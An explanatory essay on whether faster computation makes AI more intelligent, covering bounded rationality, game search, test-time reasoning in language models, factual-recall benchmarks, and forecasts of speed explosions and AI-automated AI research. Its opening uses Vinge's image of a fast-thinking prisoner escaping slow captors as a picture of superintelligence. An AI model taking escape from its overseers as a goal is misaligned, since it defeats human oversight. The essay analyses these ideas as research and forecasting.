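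Vinge's weak version is still powerful. He describes a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly, so each of their days gives the prisoner more than 2,700 years to plan an escape. Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. The example works because the prisoner starts with a human mind; a dog given the same time might also get out, but it probably wouldn't do so by understanding the lock.

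Bostrom made a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom added a collective kind, made of many smaller minds that divide the work. The speed kind has low latency and the collective kind has high throughput, but neither guarantees quality.

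Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory, so a slow, simple mind could do whatever a better one does by working through the better mind's steps. This supports the case for speed, but the simple mind would still need instructions for imitating the better one, and more speed would not supply them. *Complexity no Bar to AI* considers an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks. The ant could perhaps understand human civilization, but the understanding would end up in the notebooks instead of the ant, and something would have to set the ant up to use them well.

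Hutter makes the same point with real animals. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, without simply being faster.

People with quicker reactions tend to score somewhat higher on reasoning tests. In 2001, Ian Deary and colleagues reported on 900 Scots in their mid-fifties who took a reasoning test and pressed buttons in response to numbers on a screen. The correlation between test score and reaction time was −0.49 when there were four buttons to choose from, and −0.31 when there was only one. Even with four buttons, reaction time accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in scores. The correlation doesn't show that speeding up a person's brain would raise the score. Better health or attention could improve both results, and a time limit on a reasoning test rewards speed directly. People also have brains of the same general design, so comparing them is weak evidence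 about machines that run different programs.

### When a slow program would become perfect

The strongest argument that speed matters to intelligence comes from how Russell and Subramanian defined rationality in their 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They call an agent perfectly rational if, at every moment, it acts to get the best expected result given the information it has. No real agent can do this in a complicated world, because choosing takes time. An agent has *calculative rationality* if it eventually returns the choice that was best when it started thinking. Their example is a chess program that finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

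On a machine that takes no time to compute, the two definitions describe the same behaviour:

1. The program eventually finds the choice that was best at the start.
2. No time passes between the start and the finish.
3. So the choice is still the best one when the program acts.

The argument is valid. Earlier sections ruled out its second step for any physical machine, but a weaker version is enough, because the program only has to finish before the situation changes. In a game that allows an hour per move, a program that takes an hour can play as well as one that takes no time. So the argument depends mostly on the first step and on how much "best" is taken to mean.

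Few programs satisfy the first step. A chess program that only looks two moves ahead and counts the pieces would make the same mistakes on a faster machine, just sooner. Many AI programs are instead anytime algorithms, which have an answer ready at any moment and improve it if they get more time. With unlimited computation, some of these find the best possible answer to simple, well-defined problems. Hutter notes that in more realistic situations, especially those that involve learning, they stop improving before they reach the best answer.

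Hutter's own theory contains an exception. His imaginary agent AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives more weight to shorter programs, and picks the action with the best expected result. With infinite computing power, it would make optimal decisions in any situation. But AIXI is incomputable, so an ordinary computer could only approximate it, however fast it ran.

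The best choice also depends on what the agent knows. A perfectly rational agent that has to guess the result of a coin toss is wrong half the time, however fast its hardware. This is why Sandberg finds the promise of calculative rationality "somewhat illusory". A system can act on an event only once it has enough evidence that the event has happened, and when computers are fast, getting that information often takes longer than processing it.

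When light is limited, reading a sensor more often doesn't give a machine a clear picture any sooner. Suppose a sensor receives 100,000 photons per second. If the machine reads it 100 times a second, each reading averages 1,000 photons, with random variation of about 3 percent. At 100,000 readings a second, each reading averages one photon, and the random variation is as large as the signal. The machine can average many readings to get a clear picture, but that takes as long as using the slower readings.

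A fast system can act before it has checked its information. Sandberg reports that oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military tweeted about a war 40 years earlier. Trading programs had to react too fast to double-check. Once prices were moving, traders could no longer sensibly act on the true information alone.

Russell and Subramanian proposed *bounded optimality*, which means finding the program that behaves best on a given machine, instead of building calculatively rational programs and waiting for faster machines. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell explains that a bounded optimal program takes into account how much computation the machine can do before the world changes.

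Suppose a mail-sorting machine receives one letter every second. Program A reads an address in half a second and is right 90 percent of the time. Program B is right 99 percent of the time but needs two seconds, so each letter is gone before B has read it. On this machine, A is better. On a machine twice as fast, B finishes in time and accuracy rises to 99 percent. Further increases in speed don't reduce the remaining errors unless someone writes a more accurate program.

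They also defined a weaker standard, which a program meets if it needs only a faster machine to do as well as any other program could. Finding such a program is difficult.

### Tic-tac-toe and chess

Games make it possible to separate the effect of speed from other factors, because the rules are fixed and both players see the whole board. Hutter uses two games to show how much the effect of speed can vary between tasks.

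Tic-tac-toe has about 550,000 possible sequences of moves, counting unfinished games. A program that examines a million positions a second can search them all in about half a second and then play without ever losing. A machine a thousand times as fast plays the same moves and still draws against a perfect opponent.

Chess also has a perfect strategy, which a program could in principle find by following every line of play to the end. But chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ possible positions, and visiting each one once would take about 10²⁸ years at a billion positions a second. With gates fast enough for the 14-femtosecond addition, it might take 10²⁴ years. Faster hardware keeps making chess programs stronger, but it will never let them play perfectly by searching every position.

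In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured how much stronger a chess machine becomes when it looks further ahead. He played versions of his machine Belle against each other that were identical except for how many moves ahead they looked. Looking one move further than the opponent was worth about 200 rating points, which gives an expected score of 76 percent. Each extra move took five or six times as much computation, so doubling the speed was worth roughly 80 points, or an expected score of 61 percent. In modern programs, each doubling tends to add less as thinking time grows, partly because more games between strong players end in draws.

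The Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much search can add to a fixed level of judgment. DeepMind, its developer, reported in 2017 that the program's neural network had a rating of 3,055 when it played the move it judged best without searching, and 5,185 when it guided a search of possible continuations. By the rating formula, the version without search would score about one point in 200,000 games against the version with it.

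Better judgment can outweigh a faster search, however. In 2018, DeepMind published the results of 1,000 chess games between AlphaZero, a successor that also played chess, and Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 60,000. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. (AlphaZero wasn't short of computing power. It ran on special chips and did far more arithmetic per position.)

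In 2021, Andy Jones measured the trade-off between computation used in training and computation used during play in Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides. He trained many programs of different sizes on boards of up to nine by nine cells. Each tenfold increase in training computation reduced the computation needed during play to reach the same strength by a factor of about 15. More computing power can therefore improve a program's judgment as well as lengthen its search. The improvement in judgment comes from training, and it remains when the program plays on a slower machine.

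How large such gains look also depends on the scale. Suppose perfect chess scores 1 and a program improves from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999. Hutter notes that one could instead measure 1/(1 − score), which goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000 and has no upper limit. He finds the first scale more plausible but adds that a tiny advantage may still decide who wins, as split seconds do in sport.

### Fast arithmetic without general ability

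Fast arithmetic alone doesn't make a machine intelligent. ENIAC, built in the 1940s, added numbers 35,000 times as fast as a person with a pencil, but it could do only what its operators set it up to do. Current desktop processors are more than a million times faster than ENIAC, and they still do only what their programs specify. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second when it beat the world champion in 1997, but it couldn't play tic-tac-toe without a new program. Hutter uses Deep Blue to explain why he and Shane Legg define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under that definition, a machine that excels at only one task has low intelligence.

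This history shows that speed isn't sufficient for intelligence, but it may still be necessary. Researchers knew how to train neural networks with several layers by the 1980s, but the results stayed modest until computers could do enough arithmetic. The network that set off rapid progress in image recognition in 2012 took five to six days to train on two graphics chips. On the computers of the 1980s, the same training would have taken many lifetimes.

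Language models can be bad at arithmetic even though they run on chips that do it very fast. In 2023, a single AI chip could do more than 100 trillion multiplications a second. That year, Nouha Dziri and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to multiply whole numbers without a calculator. It got 59 percent of the products right when both numbers had three digits, and hardly any when both had four or more.

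The chip did every multiplication correctly, but it was multiplying the model's weights. GPT-4 had learned from text to predict the next token, and its training did not force the weights to carry out long multiplication. The long chain of carries was also hard to fit into the steps a model performs for one token.

Yuntian Deng and colleagues showed in 2024 that training could solve much of the problem without changing the hardware. They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with at most about a thousandth as many weights as the largest models of 2024. With ordinary training, it couldn't multiply numbers longer than four digits. They then trained it to write out all the intermediate steps, and removed those steps a few at a time until it wrote only the answer. After this training, it multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy, although it was the same size and did the same number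 of operations per token.

Models that reason before answering can write out the steps and check them. In Deng's September 2024 test, OpenAI's o1 multiplied numbers of up to nine digits fairly reliably, while GPT-4o, which answered without such reasoning, struggled beyond four. Current models can usually also write and run code, which lets them use the processor's ordinary multiplier circuit. The answer is then exact, and the multiplication itself takes only a few nanoseconds.

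### More thinking time for language models

Test-time computation is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A model can use more of it by writing a longer chain of reasoning or making several attempts. Faster hardware allows more of both in the same amount of time.

Repeated attempts are the easier case to analyse. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of being right, then:

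*chance that at least one of k attempts is right = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

If *p* is 1 percent, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of success and 1,000 make it almost certain, but if *p* is zero, even a billion attempts will fail. The formula also assumes that something can pick out the right attempt. A proof checker can do this for mathematics, and tests can often do it for software. Without a checker, the model can choose its most common answer, which helps only if its mistakes are more scattered than its correct answers.

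OpenAI's results for o1 on a US mathematics competition show both methods. GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems, while o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt per problem. This was the largest gain, and it came from training the model to reason at length. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83 percent, and using a learned scoring method to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93 percent.

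Its successor, o3, followed the same pattern on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A preview version scored 75.7 percent in December 2024, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. Each doubling of computation, of which there were between seven and eight, added an average of about 1.6 points.

Longer reasoning can also stop helping. In January 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published s1, a model with 32 billion weights. They made it reason longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to finish. This raised its score on 30 competition problems from 15 correct to 17. The gains flattened out after about six extensions, and forcing the model to continue too often could send it into repetitive loops.

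More reasoning sometimes makes a model's answers worse. In 2025, Aryo Gema and colleagues gave models simple counting questions surrounded by irrelevant numbers. Some of the models became less accurate the longer they reasoned, because they used the irrelevant numbers in their reasoning.

Models in 2026 still perform better with more computation, and their makers now let customers choose how much to pay for. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a task in the firm's general test of AI models cost $0.82 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low effort and $3.26 at maximum effort. The model's score rose with each increase in effort.

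On the same test, models differed in how much they achieved per token. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 at maximum effort, but Astra wrote 27,000 tokens per task and Fable wrote 78,000. Fable would need hardware almost three times as fast to finish in the same time.

Newer models often get better results with less reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task, while the company's previous model scored 65.7 percent and took roughly 75 minutes. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that both new models give better results on demanding tasks with fewer tokens. OpenAI has an interest in saying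 so, but Artificial Analysis found the same tendency in its own tests.

Some tests can no longer measure the value of extra thinking, because models have nearly reached the top score. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the puzzle test. A faster machine has almost no room to improve on these tests, much as in tic-tac-toe. Scores level off there because they are near the maximum, and more computation may still help on harder problems.

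### Questions of fact

Thinking should help least when the answer is a fact that the model either learned or didn't. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of such facts, in which models answer from memory, without search tools or supplied documents. Artificial Analysis describes the original test as having 6,000 questions in six broad fields. The net score is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model loses no points by admitting that it doesn't know.

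Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a later version without the questions that had become too easy, gives results for Claude Fable 5.2 at its three highest effort settings. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Effort | Right answers | Net score | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77 percent | 64 | About 13 percent |
| Extra high | 78 percent | 65 | About 13 percent |
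| Maximum | 79 percent | 67 | About 12 percent |

Each increase in effort adds about one point of accuracy. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 still does not correctly answer 21 percent of the questions, and it gives wrong answers to more than half of those instead of declining. The table compares only high amounts of thinking, so going from no thinking to some may improve accuracy more.

Earlier models also showed only small differences on the older questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports that Fable 5.1's accuracy rose from 66 to 67 percent between the two highest settings, and an earlier edition of the same page reports a rise from 56 to 57 percent for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra's net score was 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high. Any one of these one-point differences could be chance, but none of them is a large gain.

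It makes sense that further reasoning improves recall a little, because a model that can't immediately recall when a treaty was signed may remember who signed it and when that person held office. But reasoning can't recover a date that the training text never contained or that the weights didn't retain. Searching for the date would help, but then the model depends on a new source of information, and much of the wait is for the search.

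Changing the model has had larger effects than raising the effort. Artificial Analysis defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions it either answered wrongly or left unanswered. At maximum effort, this rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked two later models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, first and second in factual accuracy, but even Fable 5.2 had a hallucination rate above 50 percent at maximum effort, according to the figures in the table.

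### Open problems for less than $2,000

The mathematical results of 2026 are the most impressive evidence for the value of long computation by AI models. Willison (2026) reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that an internal version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. OpenAI estimated that each solution cost less than $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's token prices, and published versions of the results for the proof checker Lean.

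In September, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $20 per million output tokens, so $2,000 would buy at most 100 million. Generating them in a single chain would take more than eleven days at 100 tokens a second, or about eight hours at the 3,431 tokens a second that the Groq system reached. Splitting the tokens among parallel attempts would take less time, so nobody can work out the actual time from the price. Faster hardware would still deliver this kind of answer sooner, or allow a longer search in the same time.

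Willison points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. If one attempt in ten succeeded, each solution cost about $20,000. That would still be cheap compared with a mathematician's annual salary, though it leaves out the cost of training the model. Willison also mentions a more expensive search, in which Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens using its model Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography.

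The amount of computation doesn't explain the success by itself. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, 100 million output tokens cost about $6,000, which many university departments could have afforded, but nobody used it to solve problems like these. The formula for repeated attempts implies that its chance of success on each try was close to zero, so running it a thousand times as fast would probably have produced only more failed proofs. Raising that chance took better training methods and far more computation during training. Cheaper arithmetic has probably contributed most to machine intelligence by making that extra computation possible.

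## Forecasts in which faster computers speed up the design of faster computers

Human engineers think at the same speed no matter how fast the computers they build are. If AI models did the engineers' work, they would run on the computers they improve, so each gain in speed would shorten the time to the next one.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls the resulting runaway growth in speed a speed explosion. He distinguishes it from the intelligence explosion that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. Either could happen without the other. Chalmers credits the argument for a speed explosion to Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) and quotes a shorter version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published in 1996.

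### Infinite speed in four years

Yudkowsky's version has two premises:

1. Computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work.
2. AI researchers as able as human ones run on the computers and speed up with them.
3. So the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

The durations form the same kind of series as the steps of the Zeno machine, stretched from one second to four years. After n doublings, the time that has passed is:

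*time = 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years*

Physical limits prevent this series from reaching infinite speed. Computers made of ordinary matter could be at most about 100,000 times faster than today's, which is about 17 doublings.

| Doublings | Speed | Length of the latest doubling | Time left until the four-year mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 times | 1 year | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 times | 6 months | 6 months |
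| 10 | 1,024 times | 34 hours | 34 hours |
| 17 | 131,072 times | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |

Stopping after 17 doublings limits the speedup to about 130,000 times, but the process still ends only 16 minutes before the four-year mark. The exact physical limit hardly affects this timing. If the speed of light were the only limit, there would be room for about 24 doublings, and the process would stop seven seconds before the mark.

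Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but argues that speed and intelligence might still rise to the limits physics allows, far beyond the human level. In his example, intelligence rises 10 percent with each doubling of speed. After seventeen doublings, the machines would be 131,072 times as fast and about five times as intelligent, if intelligence can be measured that way. Intelligence could keep rising after speed had levelled off. Work that first took two years would then take eight minutes, so intelligence would rise another 10 percent every eight minutes for as long as the pattern held.

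The limits on gate delay therefore say almost nothing about when a speed explosion would happen. The timing depends on the first premise.

### Solomonoff's version

Solomonoff's argument concerns the cost of computing. His model has three quantities: c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human community at the start counted as 1; x is the amount of computing that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start; and R is the yearly spending on AI researchers. Two equations connect them:

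*dc/dt = R × x*

*d(ln x)/dt = A × c*

By the first equation, the community grows as fast as the money can buy machines. By the second, a community twice as large makes computing cheaper twice as fast. Solomonoff set A to 0.1733, so that the human community alone would halve the cost every four years. Combining the equations gives:

*dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R*

Because the growth of c depends on c², c becomes infinite at a definite date, whereas growth in proportion to c would be exponential. If the first year's spending buys AI researchers equal to the whole human community (R = 1), Solomonoff puts that date 4.62 years away. With a tenth of the spending, it is 11.11 years away, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years, which is less than five times as long as the wait with full spending. Solving the equation again gives about a tenth of a year less for each figure.

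He expected the starting conditions to arrive around 2025, which puts the infinite point at about 2036. He didn't believe in the infinity, since an infinity in science usually means that the equations no longer hold. But he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. By his equations, a dollar would then have to buy about 8,700 times as much computing as at the start, an improvement that would take more than 50 years at the human community's pace. He saw several new technologies coming that could cut costs by a few more orders of magnitude. Beyond that, he admitted, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

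Solomonoff's equations describe runaway growth in throughput, because cheaper computing buys more researchers, even if no single researcher thinks faster. Chalmers calls this a population explosion in a footnote. The minimum gate delay doesn't restrict this growth directly, but heat and energy do.

### Does speed double with every two years of work?

When Yudkowsky posted the argument to a mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had given too little argument for a doubling every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. Another subscriber (1996) answered the first objection by saying that the scenario only begins once computers have roughly human intelligence, and that speed alone is enough from then on. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't address the second objection.

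On the same list, Eugene Leitl (1996) denied that computer power was still doubling every two calendar years. He thought the technology had already entered its "saturation zone", and complained that memory bandwidth was hardly rising. He was too early about processors, since clock rates kept climbing until about 2004. But slow memory did become one of the main limits on speed.

Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that the scenario was an illustration of positive feedback and not a plausible forecast. Yudkowsky saw no justification for extending the doublings forever, or for assuming that AI researchers would have the same abilities and doubling time as human researchers. Yudkowsky still expected faster progress than in the scenario, because the scenario left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in intelligence.

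If each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before, the whole series takes twice as long as the first doubling. Between 1946 and 2004, the time for one addition halved about every three years, and at that pace the series would take about six years. At the pace since 2004, the first doubling would take nearly 40 years and the whole series nearly 80.

The premise looks more plausible if it concerns the number of transistors on a chip, which kept doubling long after clock rates stalled. But in 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of transistors took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over some 21 doublings, that means each took about 14 percent more work than the last. With this correction, the series adds up to about 4.7 years instead of four. The runaway disappears only if each doubling takes at least twice as much work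 as the last, because the extra work then cancels the extra speed.

Rising difficulty of the kind Bloom measured would therefore delay a speed explosion by only about eight months. But denser chips mostly add throughput, and a single AI researcher needs lower latency to think faster. One way to lower latency without faster gates is to keep a model's weights next to the chip's arithmetic circuits. Chips built this way already generate text dozens of times as fast as popular coding agents do, but engineers can make that change only once.

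### Waiting for the factory

*Sustained Strong Recursion* tests the premise with a thought experiment about how much later the next generation of chips would arrive if Intel's engineers had to work on computers from 1998, and how much sooner if they had computers from 2018, sealed so that they provided speed but no knowledge of the future. The essay argues that the older computers would not slow progress all the way to its 1998 rate. The comparison is imperfect because the engineers use computers as tools and still think at human speed, but it does separate the computers' share of the work from everything else a new chip requires.

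Part of that work is physical. A factory needs about three months to turn a blank wafer of silicon into advanced chips, and building a new factory takes years. Chemical reactions and measurements take as long for a fast designer as for a slow one. If each generation includes a fixed time of this kind, then:

*length of the nth doubling = design time / 2ⁿ⁻¹ + fixed time*

The table gives the total for 17 doublings when the first takes two years.

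| Fixed time in each generation | Time for 17 doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 4 years |
| 3 months | 7 years 9 months |
| 6 months | 11 years 6 months |
| 1 year | 19 years |
| 2 years (all of it) | 34 years |

A fixed three months nearly doubles the total. Because no doubling can then take less than three months, growth also becomes ordinary exponential growth instead of approaching infinity on a particular date. This is Amdahl's law applied to research, and it affects the timing far more than the lower limit on gate delay does.

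Researchers running 1,024 times as fast would experience each three-month wait as 256 years. Defenders of fast progress reply that the researchers could use those years to simulate designs before building them, learn more from old measurements, and plan each experiment to settle as much as possible.

Suppose one of 1,024 steps in a factory is contaminating the chips, and each test takes a month. Checking the steps one by one could take 1,023 months, or about 85 years. A cleverer engineer would test wafers halfway through the process to find which half contains the fault, then keep halving the remaining steps. This plan finds the faulty step in ten tests, which take ten months.

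But no plan can guarantee success in nine months with tests that answer only yes or no. Nine such tests have 512 possible sets of results, too few to tell 1,024 steps apart. A more informative measurement would help, and so would running several tests at once, but someone has to build the equipment first. Better thinking can greatly reduce the number of experiments without shortening any of them. (Fast researchers might also redesign the factory, so the three months needn't stay fixed, though the redesign would need experiments of its own.)

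### How much research waits on experiments

A computer can check a mathematical result almost as soon as it has one. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. In 2026, an AI model took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, but testing a cancer drug on patients takes longer than that.

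Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week by using AI. Finishing a 40-hour week's work in 33 hours is a speedup of about 1.2. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44 percent said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Forty-one percent had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Of the scientists who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted unusually keen users of AI, so the average saving could be too high.

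Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) uses an economic model to look further ahead. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the model assumes that AI takes over all non-physical research work while budgets stay the same. In the model, output then rises 15- to 16-fold in fields such as computing and mathematics, but only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40 percent of their time on physical work.

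By Amdahl's law, a project with 40 percent physical work could finish at most 2.5 times as fast, even if all the thinking were instantaneous. Anthropic's estimate is higher, presumably because it measures output. A laboratory that spends less on thinking can run more experiments in parallel, which raises output but doesn't make any single result arrive sooner. With the AI of 2026, the model gives much smaller gains, about twofold in computing and 1.4-fold in chemistry. These gains are calculated, and nobody has yet observed increases of this size.

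Robots could shorten the physical part. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes automated laboratories that work around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. A machine that runs 168 hours a week instead of 40 completes about four times as many experiments, though each reaction takes just as long. James Zou of Stanford told Hall that automation so far mostly covers some kinds of chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

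### What forecasters assume in 2026

AI research needs fewer physical steps than biology because most of its experiments are computations. A team can test a new training method on chips it already owns. Most current forecasts of self-accelerating progress therefore concern better software and don't require faster processors.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil describes a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI companies have a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better models use the pool more efficiently to produce still better models, and this continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement before the gains run out. It might produce ten years of progress in six months.

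Erdil puts the chance of this within three years at 10 to 20 percent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. His opponent in the debate, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50 percent. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects current weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

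Patel (2026), a podcaster, is closer to Kokotajlo. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel claims that automated research will fit into a single year as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. Those models came out about six years apart, so this would be roughly a sixfold acceleration.

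Even a 20-fold acceleration is only four or five doublings, so none of these forecasts comes near the physical limits on speed. They depend on how much research speeds up when the researchers work faster. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a company with the equivalent of 50,000 copies of its best programmer, each working 30 times as fast as a human. The company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as before, because other parts of the research limit progress and extra programming brings diminishing returns.

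Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, modelled the same feedback in 2025. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that it would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. In their model, software could still become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times as efficient after AI has automated the research. That range is far wider than the uncertainty about how fast gates can switch, because nobody has a good theory of the minimum computation that learning requires.

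A company with a fixed pool of chips also has to choose between fast researchers and many researchers. The 128 chips in the earlier example could run one fast researcher or 12,000 slow ones. The fast one would finish a long chain of reasoning 28 times sooner than any slow one, but the slow ones would together produce over 400 times as much text. Running experiments would leave fewer chips for researchers of either kind.

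Patel's evidence that the feedback has begun comes mostly from inside AI companies. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably caused most of the speedup. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of users increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during the summer.

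METR's finding is the most useful of the three because it concerns the rate of progress. The OpenAI figure measures how much the researchers use, and Anthropic's measures who does the work. A doubling in a year is large, but it is well short of a sixfold acceleration and covers only tasks with a clear goal.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argued that most of the difficulty lies in choosing a goal, because a model can improve its score on a badly chosen test without becoming more capable. Patel replied that AI research has good measures of general progress, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He and a student, Jerry Han, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement came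 from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. An automated researcher could do this work too, but it would still have to test each new filter in a training run, which takes time on the same chips.
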